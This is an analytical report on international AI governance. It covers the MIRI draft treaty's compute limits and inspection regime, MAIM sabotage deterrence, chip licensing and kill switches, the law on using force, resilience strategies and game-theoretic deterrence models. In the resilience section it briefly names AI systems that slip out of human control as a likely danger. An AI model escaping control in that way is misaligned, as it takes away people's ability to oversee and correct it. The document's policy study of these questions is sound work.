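The draft also limits chips, because an observer outside a data centre cannot count operations. It measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared building that inspectors can enter. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes need to reach each threshold. The draft assumes that the chips run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision format.

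| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to 10^22 operations (monitoring begins) | Time to 10^24 operations (ban begins) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Someone with 16 chips in a garage could reach the lower threshold in a week, but would have to run them continuously for two years to break the ban.

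Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on their territory, move it to a declared site and register it. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Monitoring would begin at the factory, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

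The draft rewards members by letting them keep buying AI chips and running existing models, while normally barring chip sales to non-members. MAIM has no comparable reward for a state that holds back.

Moving chips to a few known buildings also makes them easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as a gain for deterrence by denial. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they would leave data centres near cities, because they think other states could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby.

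Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. The draft treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training, into training one system across many scattered sites, and into better AI chips. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. The research ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to break it.

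The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, and this presumption connects its numerical limits to the use of force. A state that finds such a training run does not have to prove what the developers intended or how capable their system would have been. This removes most of the vagueness that critics see in MAIM's red line, but it also treats a company that breaks the limits through carelessness the same as a developer seeking world domination.

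### One breach, from detection to response

Suppose a member state other than the United States or China hides 10,000 H100s in a disused aluminium smelter. A satellite records more heat than an empty building should give off, and another member formally raises a concern.

The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. In five days the hidden chips could pass the banned threshold four times over. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve the inspection unanimously. The host then has 24 hours to open the building. Meanwhile, officials from other members may watch it and search anyone who leaves. The accuser and the accused must both accept the inspectors, and no country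 has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year.

If the Council decides within a day, inspectors enter about a week after the complaint. By then the chips could have performed about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is less than GPT-4 needed in 2023. They would have to run for almost four months to reach 10^26. A low limit gives other states time because a violator can far exceed it and still be a long way from anything the treaty is meant to prevent. That margin depends on the ban on algorithm research, and it is much smaller if the satellite detects 100,000 chips or detects them late.

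If the inspectors find the cluster, the Council can order extra monitoring, require the government to give up the chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of the chips and military strikes. Measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council should normally come before Protective Actions.

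A member that uses force must publish a statement of what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended. The other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or to retaliate for it, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

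The procedure works less well if China is the suspect, because the Council needs consensus and China could veto the inspection and presumably any finding against itself. The United States could do the same if it were the suspect. The only remaining step would be Article XII, which lets any single member with "credible evidence" take Protective Actions without a vote, and the attacker could then veto the Council's criticism. In the case that matters most, the treaty leaves the two powers with little more than the threats they would have made under MAIM, though they would also have a common limit, a register of each other's chips and inspectors already inside the declared sites.

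The earlier draft had no such veto. A majority of its 15-member council, which included the five permanent members of the Security Council, could order an inspection. Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China control because no agreement could work without them. Neither is likely to sign a treaty that lets other countries vote to search its data centres, so a treaty may be impossible without the veto.

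A member may leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it must give up or destroy its larger clusters and its chip-making equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers to leaving are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

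They also say governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, and suggest working towards it in stages, starting with joint declarations, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 resembles one of these early measures, though neither government has presented it as a step towards a limit.

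### Chips that need permission to run

A violator might also lose its computing power without an attack, if its chips needed other states' permission to keep working. The simplest design is a licence that runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of work. After that, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence.

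*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gives the example of a licence that allows one particular chip to run for 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip, the licence would last a little over six days. A regulator signs the licence with a private key, a number that only the regulator has. The chip can check the signature with a matching public key, which a thief who took the chip apart could not use to forge licences. The method is called "offline licensing" because the chip does not need a live connection to the regulator.

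A violator could block a kill switch's signal by disconnecting the data centre, but a licence expires whether or not the chip is connected. To get round it, the violator would have to tamper with the chip or stockpile licences, so a regulator would want to issue them for short periods.

How useful such chips are to a treaty depends on who can shut them off. In a scheme designed for export controls, a regulator in the exporting country would sign the licences, and the chips would enforce that country's rules. Article VII of the MIRI draft mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. But the Council acts by consensus, so China could veto the shutdown of Chinese chips.

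Scher and colleagues mention two alternatives in their notes without adopting either. American and Chinese officials could install switches in both countries' large clusters, so that each government could permanently turn off the other's. Or every new chip could need regular approval from several governments. A single veto would then stop the chips, whereas under Article VII it keeps them running.

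Joint licensing would be a powerful but dangerous form of enforcement, because either government could shut down much of the other's AI industry in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. A more selective lock would reduce that danger by blocking only forbidden training.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a lock of this kind. It would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules on it, such as a limit on the total compute in a training run or a restriction on where the chip can operate. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building the device into new chips, retrofitting it to existing ones, or approximating it with changes to firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. The British government's research agency ARIA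 commissioned their work.

Each country would still have to trust a shut-off device that its rival may have helped to design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether states could examine an existing design until they trusted it, develop a new one together, or combine redundant or adversarial designs so that none had to rely on another's work. States would also have to oversee production and deal with the many AI chips that have no such device.

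Most of this has been proposed but not built. AI chips already contain some security features, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software to help customers see where their chips are, but that software does not enforce any limit. The 2024 licensing design was estimated to be ready within 12 months in the best case as firmware, and in two to four years as sturdier hardware. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chips that could resist a capable state, and thought two to five more years was a reasonable estimate. They pointed out that owners could refuse to install a firmware update. For now, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors inside data centres.

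### Nvidia's and China's objections

US lawmakers have taken up these ideas to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a way to verify their location within six months of the bill becoming law. It would not require a shut-off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said the same month that he also wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up.

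On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American proposals to track chips, and said American experts had described remote shutdown of Nvidia's chips as a mature technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature.

A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued against built-in shut-offs in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that hackers and hostile states would look for any built-in way to disable a chip, and that customers would stop trusting American hardware. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project collapsed.

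Nvidia has a commercial interest here, but its security objection is sound. If one secret key can stop every AI chip in a country, anyone who steals it can threaten the whole country. Splitting control among several governments would make unauthorised licences harder to issue, since a thief would need every key, but it would also make an accidental or malicious shutdown easier, since losing any one key could stop the chips.

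China objected to control by a foreign government. A treaty that gave Beijing the same power over American chips would partly address that objection. Until such a treaty exists, talk of American kill switches gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, whose chips no foreign government could turn off. The United States could then end up able to disable chips mainly in friendly countries.

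### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to keep the peace, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Council could in principle declare a forbidden AI project a threat to peace, as it has done with nuclear programmes. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto, so the Council could authorise force only against other countries that none of the five wants to protect.

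The MIRI draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, and asserts that the speed of AI may require states to act before an attack. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but the traditional test requires the need to be immediate and overwhelming, leaving no time for deliberation. An early red line makes that test harder to meet. The hidden smelter would need months to produce anything dangerous, which gives other states time to negotiate and weakens their claim that they had to strike.

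Yudkowsky's precedent shows that states sometimes attack early, but it has the same problem. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a weapon that was still years away. The UN Security Council, including Israel's ally the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

A treaty could try to solve the problem through consent. A government may lawfully invite foreign forces to act on its territory, and some states have agreed to intervention in advance. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. The African Union's founding act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

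Lawyers disagree about whether such a clause permits force if the government objects at the time of the strike. The Charter prevails over other treaties, and states cannot agree to set aside the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression. On a cautious reading, advance consent lasts only until the government withdraws it, and a violator would withdraw it at once. Even then, the clause would have political value, because the violator could not claim that the strike came without warning and the other members would have promised not to retaliate.

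None of this covers countries that never joined, since a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. The MIRI draft nevertheless allows Protective Actions against them. A treaty might also not bind a state that signed under pressure, because the law of treaties voids any agreement that one state obtains by unlawfully threatening another with force. This complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that fear of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections.

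A shut-off both sides had agreed to would be much easier to defend. They would know about it when they installed the chips, and refusing to renew a licence does not require entering anyone's territory or destroying anything. Many lawyers judge cyber operations by their effects, and by that standard stopping a training cluster would probably not count as force, though stopping chips that also ran hospitals or a power grid might.

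## The case for resilience and reassurance instead of threats

MAIM and the MIRI treaty both depend on data centres that other states can disable. Several researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, argue that threats against data centres make war more likely. They think states should instead protect their AI industries well enough that an attack would achieve little.

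Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the MAIM paper in the month it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sums up their objections: neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons, neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and fear of an ill-defined threshold would leave both ready to attack at the slightest provocation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defence.

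Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because fear of retaliation deterred first strikes then, whereas MAIM would make them a normal way of keeping order.

### Why there may be no decisive moment

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps", rather than in the sudden leap that MAIM's proponents fear would put one country beyond reach. AI may transform some kinds of work while biology and strategic decision-making remain difficult, because too many causes interact in them for intelligence alone to master. Even where AI makes real discoveries, it can take years for scientists to validate them and for factories to build things. A government watching its rival would then see a lead in some fields but not others, and would never reach a point where it had to either attack or submit.

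James Fearon, an American political scientist, reaches a similar view on military grounds. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network. A country with the world's best AI and arms industry would still have little power to coerce North Korea.

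Both arguments are about AI's actual capabilities, but governments act on their beliefs about them. In a war game described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' beliefs about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain influenced how seriously they considered options that could destabilise a crisis. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military power that AGI will bring. He admits that governments have little influence over this message compared with companies that need to excite investors. MAIM depends on governments taking the danger of dominance very seriously, so convincing them of either message would weaken the other strategy.

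Mazarr reports that, for now, most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are trying to exploit AI across the economy and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). This is somewhat reassuring about the present, but a government can change its goals much faster than it can build data centres.

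### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls the proposed strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It begins with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could adopt this as official doctrine, be more open about its posture and use new AI capabilities sparingly, so that other countries do not expect to be subjugated. The two governments could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises to solve the problem and treats them as a base for further measures.

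China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but American planners still do not rely on that promise. A pledge not to attack AI projects would also be a bigger concession for the country that is behind. It would give up what may be its last resort, while the leader has less reason to sabotage its rival and so would give up little. The country behind will also want to know what the leader intends to do with its lead.

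That second promise is harder to make binding. Delaney struggles to imagine any promise that would still constrain the United States once it had overwhelming power, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work. One possibility is to write a rule into the AI itself, so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to confirm that the rule was in the system the United States actually used.

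Some of the American debate has moved away from such pledges. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, covers a Center for a New American Security report that raised the possibility of strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first. Although the report is not government policy, a Chinese planner who read it would be less inclined to trust an American promise of restraint.

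Resilient Equilibrium also calls for better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, on accidents and misuse, and on who is behind an attack. MAIM requires much of the same information, but mistakes are more dangerous under it. A government that overestimates its rival wastes money if it responds by building stronger defences, but may start a war if it responds by attacking. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's cooperation. It also recommends research into verification that both sides could accept.

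Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind and becomes desperate enough to start a preventive war. The same reasoning applies to China. If stability depends on neither country fearing defeat, American chip restrictions on China undermine stability. Mazarr writes mainly about the American side of this problem. IFP recommends investing in resilience and extending the American lead, which it hopes will provide more time. But a longer American lead would put China further behind, and American resilience would do nothing to reassure China.

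The main proposal is to build resilience, partly to protect AI projects but mostly to prepare society for harm from AI in general. This would involve stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed. Mazarr thinks the likelier dangers are engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that slip out of control, and bombing a rival's data centres would prevent few of these. Jackson (2026) adds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that if AI accidents become routine, the country that copes best with them may gain more from AI over time than the country that builds the most advanced system first.

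### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. A government that can "ride out" a nuclear attack, meaning absorb it and still respond, does not have to fire on the first warning. Applied to AI, this means making the industry hard to cripple and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-based weapons quickly. A country that can do both has less reason to panic if its rival reaches AGI first.

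Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, and keep as many options open as it can, rather than win the race or slow it down. Resilient Equilibrium relies more on promises between governments, while most of Rideout is work that a country can do alone. Rideout is therefore easier to begin, and its success does not depend on trusting China.

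However, protection is expensive, and the country pays for it before any attack. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, as forms of protection. An attacker can look for anything the defender has left exposed, including power lines and individual researchers. Defence also fails to deter if attacking is very cheap. An attacker that spends 1 on an attempt and expects to gain 100 if it succeeds will try even with a one-in-fifty chance of success.

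The size of the American AI industry already gives it some protection, because an attacker would have to disable many sites. But private companies own most of it and may refuse to trade efficiency for national resilience. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centres as increasingly valuable targets for physical attack and calls on Congress to update their security.

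Spreading data centres across other countries has its own risks. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) recounts how Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. It was the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centres. The episode is weak evidence about preventive attacks, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a training run. But it shows that a state much weaker than the United States can reach American-owned computing power, and that using sites in more countries can put some of them closer to an enemy. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that decisions about location may soon be very costly to reverse.

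### Hardening in order to win

A government could use the same defences for a more ambitious purpose. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call the strategy risky and do not endorse it outright, but say it "retains the option of decisive US victory" and is not obviously more dangerous than MAIM without agreed red lines.

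| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | Harden and retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's AI projects | Threaten to sabotage them | Promise not to attack them | Outpace them |
| One's own data centres | Keep them open to sabotage | Harden and disperse them | Harden them |
| What rivals learn | As much as inspections can safely show | Policy and intentions, though not every site | As little as possible |
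| Aim | Nobody wins alone | Neither side fears sudden defeat | One side may still win outright |

One argument for the tougher strategy is that if every bid for dominance meets sabotage, as under MAIM, today's balance of power becomes permanent and the United States loses any chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Wildeford and Delaney also read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering even a limited operation against an American data centre would have to take that into account, and might prefer to risk American dominance.

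Retaliation is part of Resilient Equilibrium too. Mazarr wants a country to keep enough ways of hitting back that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. But under Resilient Equilibrium, retaliation protects a situation that both sides can accept. The tougher strategy uses it to protect a race that the other side expects to lose, and threats work less well on a country in that position. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its rival's, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something worse than equal damage, and the rival might not believe the leader would carry out that threat over a few burnt-out transformers.

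### How hardening looks to a rival

Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two strategies a country has chosen, because both begin with reinforced buildings, backup sites and secrecy, and a promise of restraint is easy to make. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, say that a state that hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency gives "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions".

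In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of MAIM called threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", because they protect a data centre much as concrete does. The commenter thought such threats plausible but destabilising, since a rival might treat them as an act of war. The commenter also suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground data centre just because it was being built. Protection would then provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, and the danger would be greatest during construction, while a strike could still succeed.

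Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues argues that most measures that protect an AI industry add little to a country's power to attack, unlike a larger army or a new missile. Better ways of identifying attackers threaten nobody. But Mueller writes that a state cannot maximise "both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure", and will sometimes have to choose between them.

Whether a rival has reason to fear a hardened data centre depends on what an AI lead could bring. If a lead brings only economic advantage and modest military gains, a hardened data centre is no more threatening than a hardened power station. But if a lead could bring dominance, hardening protects a weapon, and the rival is right to worry. The case for hardening therefore depends on the premise that no single moment decides the race.

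### Gradual steps at high speed

AI progress in 2026 has followed much of the pattern Mazarr predicts. Companies release new models often, and the gains are far larger in some fields than in others. But the improvements have been large and close together, and AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it.

Even if AI advances in small steps, the gap between rivals can become large. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that a short lead in time can become a large lead in ability if progress speeds up. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a country six months behind needs about 1.7 times its rival's compute to match it. If automated research made progress ten times faster, six months would bring five years of improvements at the old rate, and the country would need about 240 times its rival's compute. Shortages of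 chips for experiments could prevent such a speed-up, and theft could close the gap.

Uneven AI capabilities are not always reassuring either. If AI becomes exceptionally good at AI research first, it may become good at biology and strategy soon afterwards. Some advantages also require no new factories, since a country can use a model that excels at hacking as soon as it has trained it. Mazarr's point about delay is stronger for drones, missile defences and anything else that has to be manufactured and deployed.

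In Kreps and colleagues, the contributors disagree about the timing of AGI. Mueller assumed in 2025 that it would not arrive before the 2030s and that countries would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, forecast AI able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. The pace of AI progress in 2026 makes it risky to plan around Mueller's later date. Sarah Kreps, the lead contributor, warns that the long period of uncertainty before AGI may be the most dangerous one, because governments have to guess at each other's capabilities. If she is right, a gradual path would prolong the danger.

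### Holding a compute agreement together without force

Neither Resilient Equilibrium nor AGI Rideout includes a limit on compute. Under Mazarr's proposal, both countries invest to keep up, and Frelinger and Mueller do not try to slow progress. Both proposals still give supporters of a compute agreement a reason to think it might survive without forcible enforcement, since a cheater would gain less than MAIM's proponents fear.

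Many arms treaties have worked that way. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and left the treaty in 2019. It could spend five years complaining because the forbidden missiles did not threaten its ability to retaliate. Parties to a compute agreement would have less time. They would have to detect the breach, restart their own programmes and catch up before the violator's lead became irreversible. If detection takes two months, restarting takes four and the lead becomes irreversible after a year, they have six months to catch up. If better algorithms shorten that year to five months, the lead becomes irreversible before they have restarted.

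*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states can lengthen breakout times by reducing their AI capabilities and infrastructure, and can detect breaches sooner by monitoring. It suggests this for a standoff based on sabotage, but these measures would help an agreement based on reciprocity at least as much. A strict cap would therefore need less force to uphold it than a loose one. The parties would still have to keep engineers and chips ready for a restart, and each would have to convince the others that this reserve was not preparation for a breach.

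Rewards could help, and Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues that they work best when the benefits continue and depend on good behaviour, as a steady supply of chips would. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government business, stay in lucrative markets and get help with the cost of compliance. Vaynman and Volpe prefer this to limits on AI itself, because military and civilian uses are so hard to separate that inspectors would need access to both sides' secrets. Losing such benefits would hurt a company that depends on foreign customers, but it would do little to stop a government that already had enough chips to finish what it was building.

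Fear of a shared disaster may be a better foundation for agreements than threats. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a series of games and finds that cooperation becomes possible when the players also face growing risks from misuse, proliferation and AI that does not behave as intended. Verification might then be enough to sustain an agreement, but not for a government that expects to control the technology and win the race.

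Resilience can also make verification harder. Mazarr's protective measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, while inspectors who count chips need them in a few known places. As a compromise, states could reinforce their declared data centres and let inspectors in, much as Cold War missile silos were heavily reinforced but satellites could still count them. States would have to give up concealment, and if one of them later expelled the inspectors, the others could no longer easily stop its well-protected project.

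## Does the threatened loss outweigh the prize?

Supporters of threats and supporters of resilience disagree most about how much a state could gain by breaking a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues think the gain could be power over every other state, while Mazarr and Fearon think it would be much smaller. A threat has to be more reliable if the possible gain is larger.

### A condition for deterrence

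A threat against a violator's compute can fail in three ways. Other states may not notice the breach in time, they may notice and do nothing, or they may attack without stopping the project. Let d be the chance that they detect the breach (detection alone, not the overall chance that the breach fails), w the chance that they then carry out the threat, and s the chance that the attack stops the project. A successful breach brings a prize G, and complying is worth V. An attack costs the violator L in wrecked equipment and lost work, and other states may add a punishment P, such as sanctions or strikes on unrelated targets. The threat deters a breach when

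(1 − dws)G − dw(L + P) < V

A failed breach earns nothing, and dws is the chance that the breach fails, so the first term is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. The violator suffers L and P whenever an attack comes, even if the project survives.

The table shows two cases. Both use hypothetical figures: a prize of 100, a value of 20 for complying and a loss of 10 from an attack.

| | Weaker threat | Stronger threat |
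|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (d) | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Chance the threat is carried out (w) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance the attack stops the project (s) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Chance the breach fails (dws) | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Expected prize | 76 | 18.8 |
| Expected loss from the attack | 4 | 8.6 |
| Added punishment needed (P) | more than 130 | none |

In the weaker case, each chance is at least one half, yet the breach succeeds about three times in four. Only a punishment larger than the prize would deter it. If the prize is dominance over other states, few punishments short of nuclear war are that large. The stronger threat deters the breach even if the attack does no other damage, because a 19 per cent chance of winning 100 is worth less than 20. But if the prize is 1,000 and nothing else changes, the stronger threat also needs an added punishment of more than 186.

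A government can't simply choose a bigger P, because a rival is less likely to believe a threat of worse punishment. If a harsher threat cut w from 0.5 to 0.25 in the weaker case, the punishment would have to exceed 330. Mazarr doubts that the basic threat in MAIM is credible at all, which would put w near zero. More destructive attacks involve a similar trade-off. Missiles may stop a project that hackers cannot, which raises s, but a government will hesitate longer before firing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

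Other states can also raise V, the value of complying. In the weaker case, a breach is worth 72 before any added punishment, so a state would comply if V were more than 72. Access to chips, a share in the benefits of AI, and confidence that rivals are complying all add to V.

### Does sabotage cost more than stopping?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that even a credible threat might not deter, because a state that halts its programme loses it just as surely as a state whose rivals sabotage it. Abecassis made a similar point, that an attack would not cost a determined rival enough. If they are right, the formula has to change. A failed breach leaves the violator where compliance would have left it, with V instead of nothing, and the condition becomes

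(1 − dws)(G − V) < dw(L + P)

If L and P are both zero, any chance of success makes a breach worth trying, so denial deters only when it is certain. When the threat is reliable but not certain, a small loss is enough to deter a breach. The stronger threat now needs an added punishment of about 8, while the weaker one needs more than 142.

Sabotage may leave a state worse off than stopping would, depending on what the attack destroys. A hacker who spoils a training run may set the developer back only a few weeks. A strike on a data centre also destroys chips that could have kept serving customers, and a state that never started the project would have saved the money spent on it. A state that stops under a treaty also gets its rivals' restraint in return, whereas a sabotaged state's rivals may carry on. The objection is therefore stronger against covert sabotage without a treaty than against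 openly enforcing a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection and reply, as described earlier, that threats are useful even against a rival that would race whatever the consequences, partly because the rival would have to pay for protection whether or not an attack came. They do not argue that the rival would lose more from sabotage than from stopping. The cost of protection belongs in the calculation, and unlike L, it is certain. In the weaker case, though, protection would have to cost more than half the prize to deter the rival by itself, and it would also make an attack less likely to work.

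Hendrycks and Khoja add that they do not believe a state would in practice bid for dominance at any cost if it expected such a robust response. That is plausible if the response is robust, but its robustness depends on d, w and s, which critics of MAIM also dispute.

### What restraint is worth when a rival may race

The value of complying depends on what rivals do. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this with two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is x, which is less than one half. Any acceleration lowers both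 countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. The model assumes that both governments judge the stakes the same way.

When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the two countries are in a coordination game with the same structure as the stag hunt. Both showing restraint and both racing are then stable outcomes, because each country does best by matching the other. The next table shows one country's expected payoffs for the example values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2.

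| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| This country keeps to the baseline | 60 | 36 − c |
| This country accelerates | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Fear of catastrophe can keep both countries at the baseline if c is more than 24. But once its rival is accelerating, a country does better by 24 if it accelerates too, however large c is, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way.

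Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a model of an ongoing race in which each side decides when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe that would hurt both sides equally cancels out of the decision, so greater danger does not deter either side. It also widens the range of conditions in which both sides deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

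The cancellation depends on the strong assumptions that the loser of the race gets almost nothing and that holding back does not make catastrophe less likely. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country reduces the risk by holding back, and the danger no longer cancels out completely. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their results.

Tan proposes two remedies, and both correspond to terms in the deterrence formula. The first, which corresponds to P, is a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys unsafe AI. Such a penalty does not cancel out, and it closes the suicide region if it reaches twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause one player. The second is sharing the prize, which narrows the gap between G and V. Tan thinks verification would slow the race during development but cause instability near the end, when one side could break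 out, and recommends prize-sharing to offset that instability.

### Repetition and sabotage

When countries choose repeatedly, each has a further reason for restraint, because its rival can punish it later for accelerating. In the repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn smaller returns from AI. They can agree that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on, a strategy called a "grim trigger".

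Suppose that in a round without AGI each country earns 1 from shared restraint, 0 from a shared race and 3 from accelerating alone. Keep the other numbers and set c at 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, lasting restraint is worth 69 to each country and cheating about 55. If the chance is one in two, restraint is worth 61 and cheating 63.5. The threat of a race therefore stops deterring cheating when AGI is likely to arrive soon, because there may be no later round in which to punish the cheat.

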